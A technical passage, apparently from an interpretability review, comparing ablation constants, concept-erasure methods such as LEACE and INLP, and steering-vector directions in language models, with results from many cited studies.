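Researchers who switch off whole parts of a network, such as attention heads, must also choose a replacement value. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two kinds of damage from replacing a part's output with a constant. The replacement deletes the information the output carried about the text. It can also distort what later layers compute, either by supplying information that fits a different text or by conflicting with the rest of the activation. They call this second effect spoofing.

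Replacing a component's output with any constant deletes the same information, so any difference in damage between constants must come from spoofing. Li and Janson look for the constant that changes the model's predictions least, starting from the average and improving it by gradient descent. On a task in which GPT-2-small has to name the right person in a sentence, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero for the median component, and 33.0% as much as the average. Most of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation was therefore due to the choice of zero.

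*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives a similar reason for preferring the average. Even an irrelevant component normally writes something to the residual stream, and replacing that output with zero can give later components inputs unlike those they usually receive. In the paper's experiments, zero ablation required keeping more components to maintain performance. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, adopted the learned constant.

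Finding the best constant for a concept direction would mean searching over a single number, α. The result would depend on the texts used, because the constant that changes predictions least on mostly harmless text will tend to represent harmlessness. Choosing the constant that changes predictions least suits a test of how much a model relies on a concept, but steering needs a value that represents the desired behaviour, even if it changes predictions more.

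*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence in Deep Vision Networks* (2025) proposes two such targets for image models. One is the average among samples with or without the concept, and the other is a high or low quantile of the measured values. A quantile can lie beyond the group average, as the settings that worked best for refusal in Llama 3 8B did.

The zero point can also come from a classifier. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) shows that plain ablation is the smallest edit that makes the score vᵀh zero. If the score has an intercept b, the edit must reach vᵀh = −b instead. In a logistic regression, a score of zero corresponds to a 50% probability that the concept is present, so an edit that reaches it does not bring that probability close to zero.

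### When a concept has no absent state

Even for refusal, what counts as "absent" is partly a convention. Marshall and colleagues treat answering as the absence of refusal, but note that they could have made the opposite choice. Swapping the labels would replace α with 1 − α and leave the set of possible edits unchanged.

The convention is harder to justify for occupation or gender. A text about a nurse can become a text about a teacher, but neither occupation is the absence of the other. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *LIBERTy* when testing methods that estimate how much a concept affects a model's prediction. They used LEACE for medical symptoms, which a patient can lack, but not in their datasets on job applications and workplace violence. They argue that erasure is ill-defined when a concept changes between two states that are both present.

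The formula itself has no such restriction. *LEACE* treats all classes alike and requires only that their averages become equal. What lacks a clear meaning is the resulting activation. With several occupations, the common average is

μ = Σ pⱼμⱼ,

where pⱼ is the share of texts with occupation j and μⱼ is their average activation. If 60% of the texts describe nurses, 30% teachers and 10% surgeons, the erased activations average to a blend in those proportions. Equal weights would remove the dependence on the dataset, but the result would still be a blend that may not resemble any real text.

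The replacement value affects how large a concept's effect appears. Suppose a prediction is a linear score, and we want to know how it changes when a text about a man becomes one about a woman. LEACE moves the average representation of texts about men only as far as the overall average. If half the texts are about women, the average score for texts about men changes by half the full effect, and if a tenth are, it changes by a tenth. So if we compare concepts by the effect of erasing them, the results partly depend on how common each concept's values are.

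Even when a concept has a clear absent state, the estimate can be poor. On the symptom data, LEACE correctly ordered the effects of changing different symptoms only 46% of the time. The best method, which looked up similar texts with the desired symptom, did so 75% of the time. The LEACE figure covers fewer models, so the two aren't strictly comparable.

When a concept has no absent state, we can choose a destination value for it. Adding μⱼ − μ to every output of LEACE gives all the groups the average of occupation j, which replaces the original occupation with the chosen one. If only some texts should change, the edit must also distinguish the source from the destination. In the horse-to-motorcycle test from *MidSteer*, when the prompt already asked for a motorcycle, the doubled version of LEACE reduced the image's similarity score for "motorcycle" from 70.7 to 53.3, while the edit with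 a specified destination left it at 70.7.

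## Does the direction that detects a concept best also steer it best?

The direction that detects a concept best usually doesn't steer it best. The mean difference δ tends to steer better than a probe's weights, even when the probe detects the concept better. Sometimes a direction between the two steers best, and in some attention heads adding δ reduces the concept instead of increasing it.

### Filter and pattern

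A probe's weights specify how to combine the numbers in an activation into a score, not how those numbers change when the concept is present. In the small picture, the best probe, h₁ − h₂, uses h₂ only to cancel noise in h₁. If we steered by adding the weights (1, −1), we would lower h₂, even though h₂ doesn't fall when the concept is present.

Haufe and colleagues explained this distinction in 2014 for brain imaging, where it is tempting to read a classifier's weights as a map of brain activity. They treated the weights w as a filter. The corresponding pattern is the covariance between the activation and the filter's score:

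Cov(h, wᵀh) = Σw.

For the Fisher direction, w = Σ_W⁻¹δ, substituting Σ = Σ_W + p(1 − p)δδᵀ gives

Σw = (1 + p(1 − p) δᵀΣ_W⁻¹δ) δ.

The pattern for the Fisher direction is therefore a multiple of δ. In the two-dimensional example, Σw = [[3, 1], [1, 1]] (2, −2) = (4, 0), which is 2δ.

In these terms, LEACE measures with the filter and edits along the pattern, while INLP uses the filter for both.

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) described the same problem in language models. If an unrelated feature's direction isn't quite perpendicular to the truth direction, logistic regression tilts its weights away from that feature.

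These arguments are a reason to expect δ to steer better, but not a guarantee, because they show only how activations differ when the concept is present. The rest of the model may not respond to that difference.

### The causal inner product

Probe weights and steering vectors are different kinds of object because they scale in opposite ways when the activation's units change. If we multiplied every h₂ by ten, the second entry of δ would grow tenfold, but a probe's second weight would have to be ten times smaller to give the same scores. We therefore need a rule for converting probe weights into a steering vector. One option is to multiply by Σ, which reflects how activations vary in the data.

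Park, Choe and Veitch proposed another in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2024), based on the model's outputs. At the end of the network, the model has an output vector g for each token and scores that token by gᵀh. The log-odds of "queen" over "king" are therefore

(g_queen − g_king)ᵀh,

so the difference between the two output vectors measures gender without any training. A good steering direction should raise this score and leave unrelated ones alone, such as the score for "King" over "king".

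Suppose that (1, 0) measures gender and (1, 1) measures capitalisation. Adding (1, 0) to an activation raises both scores by 1. Adding (1, −1) raises the gender score by 1 and leaves the capitalisation score unchanged, so (1, −1) is the better steering direction.

The causal inner product is a way of measuring angles that makes the measuring directions of independent concepts perpendicular. Under certain independence assumptions, Park, Choe and Veitch use

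⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀC⁻¹v,

where C is the covariance of the output vectors across the vocabulary. The steering direction for a measuring direction u is then C⁻¹u. In the example, if output vectors vary independently and equally along the two measuring directions, C = [[2, 1], [1, 1]] and C⁻¹(1, 0) = (1, −1), as required. Whitening the output vectors, and transforming the activations to keep every score the same, turns the two directions into a single vector.

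The rules based on Σ and on C⁻¹ need not agree, because the Σ rule depends on which texts we collected and the C⁻¹ rule depends on how the model turns its final activation into predictions. The C⁻¹ rule also applies only at the last layer, because the model doesn't multiply activations from the middle layers directly by the output vectors.

### Steering by the change in predictions

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* that controlling the differences between token scores doesn't control the tokens' probabilities. After "He is my", steering from male to female should move probability from "father" to "mother". But adding a vector can also raise the score of "friend", which leaves less probability for both.

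Their method, dual steering, starts from a probe with weights β. It looks for the activation h' that reaches a chosen probe score, βᵀh' = c, while changing the model's predictions as little as possible, as measured by KL divergence. Let φ(h) be the average output vector, with each token weighted by its current probability. Apart from a constant, the divergence is A(h') − φ(h)ᵀh', where A is the term that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The gradient of A is φ, so at the minimum φ(h') − φ(h) must be a multiple of β:

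φ(h') = φ(h) + tβ.

Dual steering therefore adds the probe's weights to the average output vector instead of the activation. For a small step, the required change in the activation is

Δh = ε C_h⁻¹β,

where C_h is the covariance of the output vectors weighted by the current probabilities. This is the same conversion as in the causal inner product, except that likely tokens count for more. Since C_h depends on the text and changes after every step, dual steering doesn't add a fixed vector.

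Park and colleagues also prove that dual steering changes everything except the target concept as little as possible. The proof assumes that the model's choice within a pair, such as "father" or "mother", is independent of which pair it is considering. It also assumes that the probe gives the correct probability of the concept for every possible activation, a requirement they call stringent.

The formula fails when the model is nearly certain of its next token. If only "father" and "uncle" have non-negligible probability, C_h contains almost no variation between male and female words, and no small step leads towards "mother". The practical version therefore adds a multiple of the identity matrix to C_h and takes many short steps. With a very large multiple, it would reduce to ordinary addition of β.

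The tests used Gemma-3-4B for changes such as English to French or a plain verb to its third-person form. They also used MetaCLIP-2, which matches captions to images. Ordinary addition and dual steering both raised the target concept's probability to nearly 1, but dual steering preserved the other probabilities better. For a text ending in "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates", while ordinary addition moved much of it to unrelated tokens such as "to". When MetaCLIP-2 was steered from cat to dog, ordinary addition temporarily made the model rank a picture containing both animals first.

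When the direction was the mean difference between activations, ordinary addition did well for several concepts. It kept probability within the relevant pairs of words, although it could still change the ranking of other outputs. This fits the argument about units, because a mean difference is already the kind of vector one can add to an activation. The tests used two kinds of mean difference as probes, so they don't show how much dual steering would help with a trained probe. They also cover only the final layer.

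### Similar detection, different steering

The mean difference had already done better in comparisons at earlier layers, such as the tests of inference-time intervention. Marks and Tegmark found that mean differences classified true and false statements about as accurately as other probes, including on new kinds of data, but had more influence on the model's outputs.

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made the comparison on a much larger scale, with 500 concepts at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and 144 training examples per concept. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, so random guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for use of the concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction, and the final score was the harmonic mean of the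 three ratings.

| Direction | Detection (AUROC) | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |

The mean difference and the probe detected concepts equally well, but the mean difference scored more than twice as high for steering. Linear artificial tomography, the method from representation engineering, detected concepts much less accurately than the probe but steered slightly better. Detection accuracy was therefore a poor guide to steering. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894, higher than steering with any of these directions.

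ReFT-r1 shows that one direction can both detect and steer a concept well. Wu and colleagues trained it for both tasks together, using the model's output probabilities to learn the effect of steering. Its detection score barely dropped, and its steering score was more than double that of the mean difference. Many directions can detect a concept about equally well, so training a probe only for detection does not favor one that also steers well.

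These comparisons don't show whether the mean difference steers better because of its direction or because it pushes the model harder. In the tests of inference-time intervention, it also disturbed ordinary predictions more. The fluency and relevance ratings in *AXBENCH* penalise excessive pushing, but they don't make the disturbance equal across directions.

### From the probe to the mean difference in steps

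Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, removed that difference and tested directions between the two as well. They used the Fisher formula with a penalty λ, which turns towards δ as λ grows:

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹δ,

scaled to length 1. They measured λ in units of τ, the average within-group variance per dimension. In the small picture τ is 1.5, and at λ = τ the direction is (2.5, −1), about 22 degrees from δ, compared with 45 degrees for the Fisher direction.

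The tests used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, each edited at a layer a little before the middle. For each model and concept, Sadeghi and Becker did the following:

1. Compute δ and Σ_W from half of the questions or reviews, using answers from TruthfulQA for truthfulness and Yelp reviews for sentiment.
2. Build 13 directions, with λ from 0.001τ to 1,000τ, and add δ itself as the endpoint.
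3. Measure how well each direction detects the concept in the other half.
4. Add each direction at six strengths, and record both the steering effect and the change in predictions on 200 unrelated sentences from Wikipedia.
5. Compare all the directions at the strength where they change those unrelated predictions by the same small amount.

For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in how strongly the model preferred the true answer to the best false answer. For sentiment, it was the change in the odds of positive over negative words after "Overall, the experience was". The edit pushed each activation in a fixed direction, but it scaled the push to the activation's length, so the size of the push varied slightly.

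Detection was best near λ = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, and fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at δ. Steering was strongest at λ between 10τ and 316τ, much closer to δ. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had only 21% to 64% of the effect of δ. No direction steered truthfulness clearly better than δ did. The largest gain was 9.6%, in Qwen, just short of the 10% the researchers had required in advance.

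The sentiment results were weaker evidence for δ. The best probe steered about as well as δ, with 99% to 111% of its effect, and a direction between them steered better than either. When the researchers chose that direction on one set of reviews and tested it on another, its effect was 27% to 56% larger than δ's.

This advantage depended largely on the texts. The probe used the first 120 words of each review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. Sadeghi and Becker therefore repeated the experiment with the same texts for detection and steering. For truthfulness, this meant removing an instruction from the steering prompt. The table gives effects relative to δ, with the original texts first and the matched texts second.

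| Concept and model | Direction at λ = τ | Best direction chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.21 / 0.29 | 1.01 / 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 / 0.19 | 1.10 / 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 / 1.30 | 1.07 / 1.87 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.76 / 0.22 | 1.31 / 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 / 0.34 | 1.56 / 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 / 0.54 | 1.27 / 0.99 |

With matched texts, the sentiment advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. In all six cases, the best steering directions were still closer to δ than the best probes were. However, matching also changed the λ of the best sentiment probe, from 3τ to 32τ in Llama, so the figures for λ = τ exaggerate how badly the best probe would steer there.

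Gemma's truthfulness result is a real exception to δ's advantage. With matched texts, the direction near the best probe steered 1.3 times as strongly as δ, and a direction slightly further along did better still. This is mainly because δ's effect fell from 0.56 to 0.19 when the instruction was removed. Correcting for scatter can remove some of the unrelated differences that δ includes.

The separation between detection and steering also held across layers. In tests of two concepts in three models at ten depths, the best steering directions lay further towards δ than the best detection directions in 59 of 60 combinations. The exception was an early layer of Llama, where δ hardly steered at all. The rule allowed the ranges of best steering and detection directions to overlap, but they didn't overlap in 55 of the 59 combinations.

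Sadeghi and Becker found that they could predict much of the pattern by assuming that the model responds only to the part of a push that lies along δ. Under that assumption, another direction's effect, as a fraction of δ's, is its cosine with δ multiplied by how much harder it can push than δ for the same side effect. Directions near the best probe could push 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard, but this didn't make up for their low cosines of 0.25 to 0.46. For truthfulness in Qwen, the calculation predicts 33% of the effect of δ, and the measured figure was 25%. The calculation underestimates the effect in Gemma, where δ has a large component that contributes to neither detection nor steering.

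The study had fewer examples than dimensions, so the covariance matrix had no inverse and the detection end of the range is not the exact Fisher direction. An equal disturbance on Wikipedia sentences also doesn't guarantee an equal disturbance on the task. But the study shows that the mean difference's advantage for truthfulness doesn't simply come from a stronger push.

Another test used a linear map to transfer directions from one model to another. Probe weights and steering vectors change in opposite ways when the units change, so each needs its own conversion rule. After the transfer, probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance, and mean differences kept 44% to 93% of their steering effect. The mean difference lost more than the probe in 11 of 12 pairs, but nine pairs were inconclusive by thresholds set in advance, and the maps fitted the concept texts poorly.

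### When good detection gives no effect, or the opposite one

Steering with the mean difference can also fail. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) studied mean differences in single attention heads, the vectors that inference-time intervention adds. For five concepts in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B, they steered every head that detected the concept well, at more than 40 positive and negative strengths.

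In all 15 combinations of model and concept, the researchers found heads where adding the mean difference reduced the concept and subtracting it increased the concept. One vector detected wealth-seeking in Qwen with an AUROC of 0.97, but the model's wealth-seeking score fell steadily as the steering strength rose. The score was up to 0.5 higher with the vector subtracted than with it added. The researchers chose the three most strongly inverted heads in each combination, so their 45 examples show that such heads exist but not how common they are.

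The worst-case theorem for δ doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that later layers compute a useful score from the edited activation, and a single head supplies only part of what they use. Suppose that, on texts with the concept, one head raises the model's final score by 3 and another lowers it by 1. The total still rises by 2, so the model recognises the concept, and a probe can detect it in either head. But adding the second head's mean difference lowers the score. This is only one possible explanation, and Torop and colleagues don't establish the cause.

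Inverted vectors, which steer opposite to the intended direction, can often be detected without generating any text, by steering one head and measuring the response in later heads that also detect the concept. If adding the vector moves those heads' activations towards their own positive examples, it probably has the intended effect, and if it moves them the other way, it is probably inverted. The sign of the average response correctly classified 81% of 90 selected vectors.

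Torop and colleagues then used this test to correct inference-time intervention, reversing the vector in every head with a negative response. They ran 30 experiments, trying to increase and to reduce each of the five concepts in each model. The correction improved the results of 27, by 0.9% to 138%, and the three failures were all in Qwen. Without steering, Gemma scored 0.71 for truthfulness. The original method left the score at 0.71 when used to increase truthfulness and raised it to 0.75 when used to reduce truthfulness. The corrected method raised the score to 0.82 and lowered it to 0.65, respectively. The researchers chose the number of heads and the steering strength separately for the original and corrected methods, so part of the gain may come from settings that became useful only after the signs were right.

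Detection can also succeed at a layer where steering has no effect. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) trained logistic regressions that classified at least 93% of examples correctly at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, but adding the mean difference at early layers did not change the probability of the target word.

Steering tended to succeed when the answer could already be decoded from that layer's activation with the model's own output vectors, a test known as the logit lens. Across 24 pairs of concepts and five models, the rank correlation between this measure and the steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91. Part of the correlation comes from concepts that scored near zero on both. Without them, it fell to about 0.5 in two of the smaller models but stayed at 0.84 or above in the larger ones.

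In one demonstration, Billa used a vector to steer Gemma-2-2B from London to Paris. Adding it at layer 22 of 26 made the model place Big Ben in Paris, but adding it at the middle layer changed nothing. The experiments measured the probability of a single next word, which favours layers close to the output, so they don't show that late layers are best for every purpose. Contrastive activation addition changed broader behaviours from layers near the middle.

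### Reusing probe and INLP directions

A direction from INLP is a probe's weight vector, so it has the same weakness when used for steering. Later rounds can give even worse steering directions, because each new classifier is trained only on what remains after the earlier directions are removed.

A complete run of INLP does contain the mean difference, though. If the combined projection leaves no gap between the group averages, then δ must lie entirely within the directions that INLP removed. Writing those directions as w₁, w₂ and so on, each with length 1, we get

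δ = (w₁ᵀδ)w₁ + (w₂ᵀδ)w₂ + …

In the two-dimensional example, the two INLP directions point along (1, −1) and (1, 1). Each is 45 degrees from δ, but their weighted sum is (1, −1) + (1, 1) = (2, 0), which is δ. If INLP runs for dozens of rounds, none of its directions has to be close to δ. Anyone who has the labelled examples can calculate δ directly, so they don't need INLP to find a steering vector.

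If only a probe's weights w are available, unlabelled activations are enough to calculate its pattern, Σw. This pattern is a multiple of δ only when w is the Fisher direction. Multiplying a vector that already points along δ by Σ would turn it towards the direction in which the activations vary most. In the small picture, Σδ = (6, 2), which is 18 degrees away from δ. A regularised probe lies somewhere between these two cases, so its pattern would also need testing as a steering vector.

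A probe may be more useful for deciding when to steer. Sadeghi and Becker used δ to push models towards answering "I don't know" to questions about obscure facts. They compared steering every question with steering only those that a probe had flagged as probably unanswerable, at strengths where both methods lost the same number of correct answers. On questions where the model had given an uncertain wrong answer, selective steering raised the rate of "I don't know" by 29 percentage points in Llama, compared with 25 for steering every question. The increases were 25 and 12 points in Qwen, and 17 and 15 in Gemma. Each method lost only four correct answers in Gemma, so the comparison there is imprecise.

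For this concept, the probe's weights also steered nearly as well as δ in Qwen and Gemma, though less well in Llama. A probe direction can therefore steer well, but you can't tell from its detection score whether it will. To find out, you have to add it to the model at several strengths, with both signs, and measure the change in behaviour.

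## What can still be read from a representation after each edit?

What can still be read after an edit depends on whether the reader is a new probe or the model's own later layers. A new probe is trained after the edit and can adapt to it, while the later layers keep their old weights. Adding a vector therefore changes the input to the later layers but removes no information that a new probe could use. LEACE prevents a new linear probe from recovering the concept on the texts used to fit the eraser. Nonlinear probes can often still recover it, and only an experiment can show how the later layers respond.

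New probes matter most to people who share representations, because a recipient can train any classifier on them. People who want to change a model's behaviour care more about what its later layers can still read from the edited representation.

### Damping compared with deletion

A new probe can still read a concept after an edit that only damps it. As with an incomplete projection, the probe can compensate for any edit h' = m + A(h − m) where the matrix A is invertible. If the original probe had weights w, a new probe with weights (A⁻¹)ᵀw and a different intercept gives every text its original score.

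Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, compared this kind of damping with erasure. A conceptor is a soft filter fitted to the covariance of activations that have the concept. Its complement shrinks the directions in which those activations vary most. Along a direction with variance λ, it multiplies each deviation from the average by

1 / (1 + a²λ),

where a is a setting called the aperture. The factor is never zero, so the edit is invertible.

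The tests used three language models of up to 8 billion parameters and seven traits, including sycophancy and humour. There were 200 activations for each model and trait, half from replies to an instruction to show the trait and half from replies to the opposite instruction. Each round used 120 activations to fit the edit, 40 to train a new linear probe and 40 to test the probe. The table gives the probe's average accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, and the mean squared change made by the edit, as a share of the activations' variance.

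| Edit | Dimensions removed | Accuracy of new probe | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 89.3% | 0 |
| Conceptor complement | 0 | 89.3% | 0.1% |
| Random projection | 1 | 89.3% | 2% |
| LEACE | 1 | 66.3% | 8% |
| INLP | 1 | 82.9% | 8% |
| INLP | 20 | 66.9% | 55% |
| Random projection | 20 | 89.1% | 44% |

LEACE reduced accuracy by 23 points with one dimension, and INLP needed 20 dimensions and a change seven times as large to match it. The conceptor result agrees with the algebra but hardly tests it, because the filter barely changed the activations at this aperture.

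LEACE did not bring probe accuracy down to 50% on new activations because 120 examples give only a rough estimate of δ in 1,536 to 4,096 dimensions. A probe trained on 40 examples is also weak, so a better probe might have recovered more.

INLP can leave even more information readable. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tried to erase the signal that separates correct from incorrect statements in five language models. The AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.94 before erasure. R-LACE reduced it to about 0.5 in every model, while 32 rounds of INLP left it between 0.58 and 0.75.

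Razdan and Balamurugan also generated text with an invertible edit that doubled every activation's deviation from the concept's average, with and without the conceptor filter. A new linear probe could in principle recover the same scores from either version, yet 285 of 480 pairs of replies differed in wording. The filter had no consistent effect on how strongly the replies showed the trait. Changing one sampled word can redirect the rest of a reply, so different wording is weak evidence of a meaningful effect. Razdan and Balamurugan did not generate text after LEACE or INLP.

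### Nonlinear probes

If two groups have equal averages, a linear probe can't tell them apart, but the groups can still differ in spread or shape. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) measures how much a nonlinear probe can recover from such differences. One of its two datasets contains 176,000 tweets, labeled by sentiment (happy or sad) and by style (African-American or Standard American English). The second label is called "race" in the dataset, but it describes how the tweet is written. An encoder finetuned to predict sentiment produces the tweet representations. The other dataset is the biographies from the earlier erasure experiments, represented by BERT.

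The LEOPARD paper compared LEACE with three nonlinear erasers: FaRM, KRaM and LEOPARD. FaRM and KRaM train neural networks to spread out the representations within each group until the groups overlap. LEOPARD looks for an orthogonal projection that gives the two groups the same distribution. The version shown here first applies an orthogonal form of LEACE. The probes and task classifiers were small neural networks trained on the edited representations, and the figures are averages over five runs.

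| Edit | Dialect | Sentiment | Gender | Profession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0% | 75.8% | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEACE | 84.5% | 75.7% | 98.6% | 79.8% |
| FaRM | 53.7% | 73.9% | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 53.7% | 73.9% | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD | 57.2% | 70.2% | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Guessing the concept | 50.0% | – | 53.5% | – |

After LEACE, the probe lost only 3.5 points on dialect and less than one on gender. LEACE still made gender somewhat harder to learn. Saillenfest and Lemberger measured this with description length, which grows with the effort a probe needs to reach a given accuracy. Description length rose from 2.7 to 15.7 kilobits after LEACE and to more than 190 after the nonlinear erasers.

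Erasing dialect with FaRM or KRaM lowered sentiment accuracy by about 2 points, but erasing gender lowered profession accuracy by 24 to 29 points. Part of the difference may come from the data, since the tweets are balanced for dialect and sentiment, while many professions in the biographies are mostly male or mostly female. This imbalance can't explain most of the loss, because the encoder from Simai and colleagues kept profession accuracy at about 74% on BERT while hiding gender equally well. On representations from DeepSeek-LLM-7B, profession accuracy was about 76% and gender accuracy was 57%. On Llama-3.2-1B, profession accuracy was 81%, but gender could still be predicted with 63% accuracy.

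Deleting one well-chosen dimension stops a linear probe from detecting gender, but LEOPARD had to delete 618 of BERT's 768 dimensions to reduce a nonlinear probe's accuracy to 55.9%. With nearly half the dimensions deleted, the nonlinear probe was still 73% accurate. The view that gender is spread over hundreds of directions is therefore more accurate for nonlinear information than for linear information.

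A probe that recovers the concept proves that it is still there, but a probe can also fail because it is too weak. Saillenfest and Lemberger point out that the functions FaRM and KRaM learn become nearly, but not completely, non-invertible during training. Some of the concept could therefore survive in a form that these probes didn't find.

### Readable within each class

Even a perfect eraser can leave a concept readable to someone who knows something else about the text or image. Suppose the task label W and the concept label Z are independent fair coin tosses, and the edited activation records only whether they match. No classifier can predict Z better than chance from the activation alone, but anyone who also knows W can work out Z exactly.

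He and colleagues tested for this problem on 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to hide was a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. The two are closely associated, since 88% of images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the rest. Someone who knows only the diagnosis can therefore predict the tube with an AUROC of

½ + (0.88 − 0.11)/2 ≈ 0.89.

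Representations edited with LEACE would pass two common checks that a hospital could run. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the images used to fit the eraser, but LEACE guarantees that result. On new images, the best attack on the edited representations scored 0.80, lower than an attack using the diagnosis alone, which seems to show that the representations disclose nothing beyond the diagnosis.

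He and colleagues then gave the attacker the diagnosis and compared only patients with the same diagnosis. Within these groups, the AUROC was 0.77, down from 0.87 before erasure. A linear attacker reached 0.61. Fitting LEACE to the same images that were under attack removed the sampling error, but a linear attacker still scored 0.56 among patients without a collapsed lung and 0.53 among those with one. These above-chance scores reflect the conflict He and colleagues proved between global and within-class guardedness.

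LEACE also made the diagnosis itself harder to read, mainly for linear classifiers. A new linear classifier's AUROC for a collapsed lung fell from 0.91 to 0.73, while a small neural network's fell only from 0.92 to 0.90. TC-LEACE, which removes the differences within each diagnosis, kept the linear classifier's AUROC at 0.87. The tube was about as readable within each diagnosis after TC-LEACE as after LEACE, so for this pair of labels, the extra damage from LEACE did not hide the tube any better within a diagnosis.

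The medical evidence comes from a single pair of labels, and each test set had only 34 images with a tube but no collapsed lung, so He and colleagues repeated the test on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, using four image models. After LEACE, a new linear probe averaged 0.54 to 0.55 on unseen faces, and a nonlinear one averaged 0.86 to 0.90. Within task classes, LEACE left 92% to 97% of the above-chance signal. Most of these pairs are only weakly associated, so the remaining signal here comes mainly from nonlinear information rather than from the conflict between global and within-class erasure. TC-LEACE's advantage for linear classifiers appeared only in strongly associated pairs, and over all 85 pairs it was not significant on the statistical test chosen in advance.

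A third method uses each image's true label to subtract the mean difference, which is essentially what oracle LEACE does. Among X-rays with the same diagnosis, this made the representations more revealing, raising a nonlinear attacker's AUROC by 0.07 to 0.14 over unedited representations. EleutherAI's warning about oracle LEACE therefore applies to medical data too.

### What the model's own layers still use

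Amnesic probing tests the later layers directly, but the model's performance also drops if the eraser damages anything beyond its target. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the original BERT experiments with three erasers, removing grammatical relations (such as subject and object), fine-grained parts of speech, or coarse ones (such as noun and verb).

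INLP used 779, 765 and 240 projections for the three properties, although BERT's representations have only 768 dimensions. Mean projection and LEACE used 41, 45 and 12, one per category. As a control, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues deleted the same number of random directions. The table shows how often BERT predicted the right word after each edit.

| Edit | Grammatical relations | Fine parts of speech | Coarse parts of speech |
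|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| INLP | 8.7% | 14.6% | 73.0% |
| Random, as many as INLP | 4.7% | 4.9% | 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% | 65.4% | 86.9% |
| LEACE | 86.8% | 71.0% | 90.2% |
| Random, as many as LEACE | 93.7% | 94.0% | 94.0% |

For two of the three properties, INLP harmed BERT's predictions less than random deletion did. Losing so many dimensions is enough to ruin the predictions, so INLP's results for those two properties give no evidence that BERT uses them. With LEACE, erasing fine-grained parts of speech lowered the score by 23 points, while random deletion barely changed it, so BERT appears to use them.

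Elazar and colleagues originally reached that conclusion using INLP. Accuracy was 12% after they erased fine parts of speech and 56% after random deletion. In the repeat, INLP ran for more rounds, which made accuracy lower after random deletion than after erasure. An INLP result can therefore depend on when the procedure stops.

INLP also changed the representations far more. After it removed grammatical relations, the average cosine between the original and edited representations was 0.31, compared with 0.83 for mean projection and 0.92 for LEACE. Removing coarse parts of speech with INLP made BERT 16 points worse at predicting nouns and 10 points worse at verbs. With LEACE, BERT predicted verbs equally well and nouns about 1 point better, but it was 68 points worse at determiners such as "the". BERT may rely on parts of speech mainly to predict function words, and INLP's wider damage partly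 hides this pattern.

A new linear probe for grammatical relations scored 14.3% after either LEACE or mean projection, but BERT's accuracy fell by 15 points after mean projection and only 7 after LEACE. Since both edits remove the property equally well for a linear probe, about half of the loss from mean projection probably comes from something other than removing the property. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues recommend trying mean projection first because it takes less compute, but LEACE is safer for estimating how much a model relies on a property.

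The random control matches the number of deleted directions but not the size of the change, and random directions usually carry less variance. Representations kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.97 with the originals after the random deletion matched to LEACE, compared with 0.89 to 0.95 after LEACE itself. Some of LEACE's extra effect could therefore come from its larger edit.

A second control gave BERT the true labels back. Accuracy then reached about 97% for every property after LEACE or mean projection, but only 87% after INLP had removed grammatical relations. INLP had therefore deleted something that the labels couldn't replace. The labels may not account for the whole recovery, because 97% is higher than BERT's original score and the test also changed the part of the model that predicts words.

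Amnesic probing is harder to interpret when performance doesn't drop. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that a model may keep a second copy of the information or reach the same answer by another route. The model may also not use the property, even though a probe can read it. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studied recurrent networks that solve Sudoku, mazes and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Linear probes could read many features of each puzzle from the networks' activations, but removing the directions those probes used had little effect on performance, or about as much effect as removing random directions.

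## How do the edits compare in effect and side effects?

Direct comparisons provide fairly firm evidence that LEACE damages unrelated text less than orthogonal projection does when both remove a similar amount of a concept from a model's output. The evidence comparing addition with erasure is much weaker because few experiments include both.

### Gender and dialect bias

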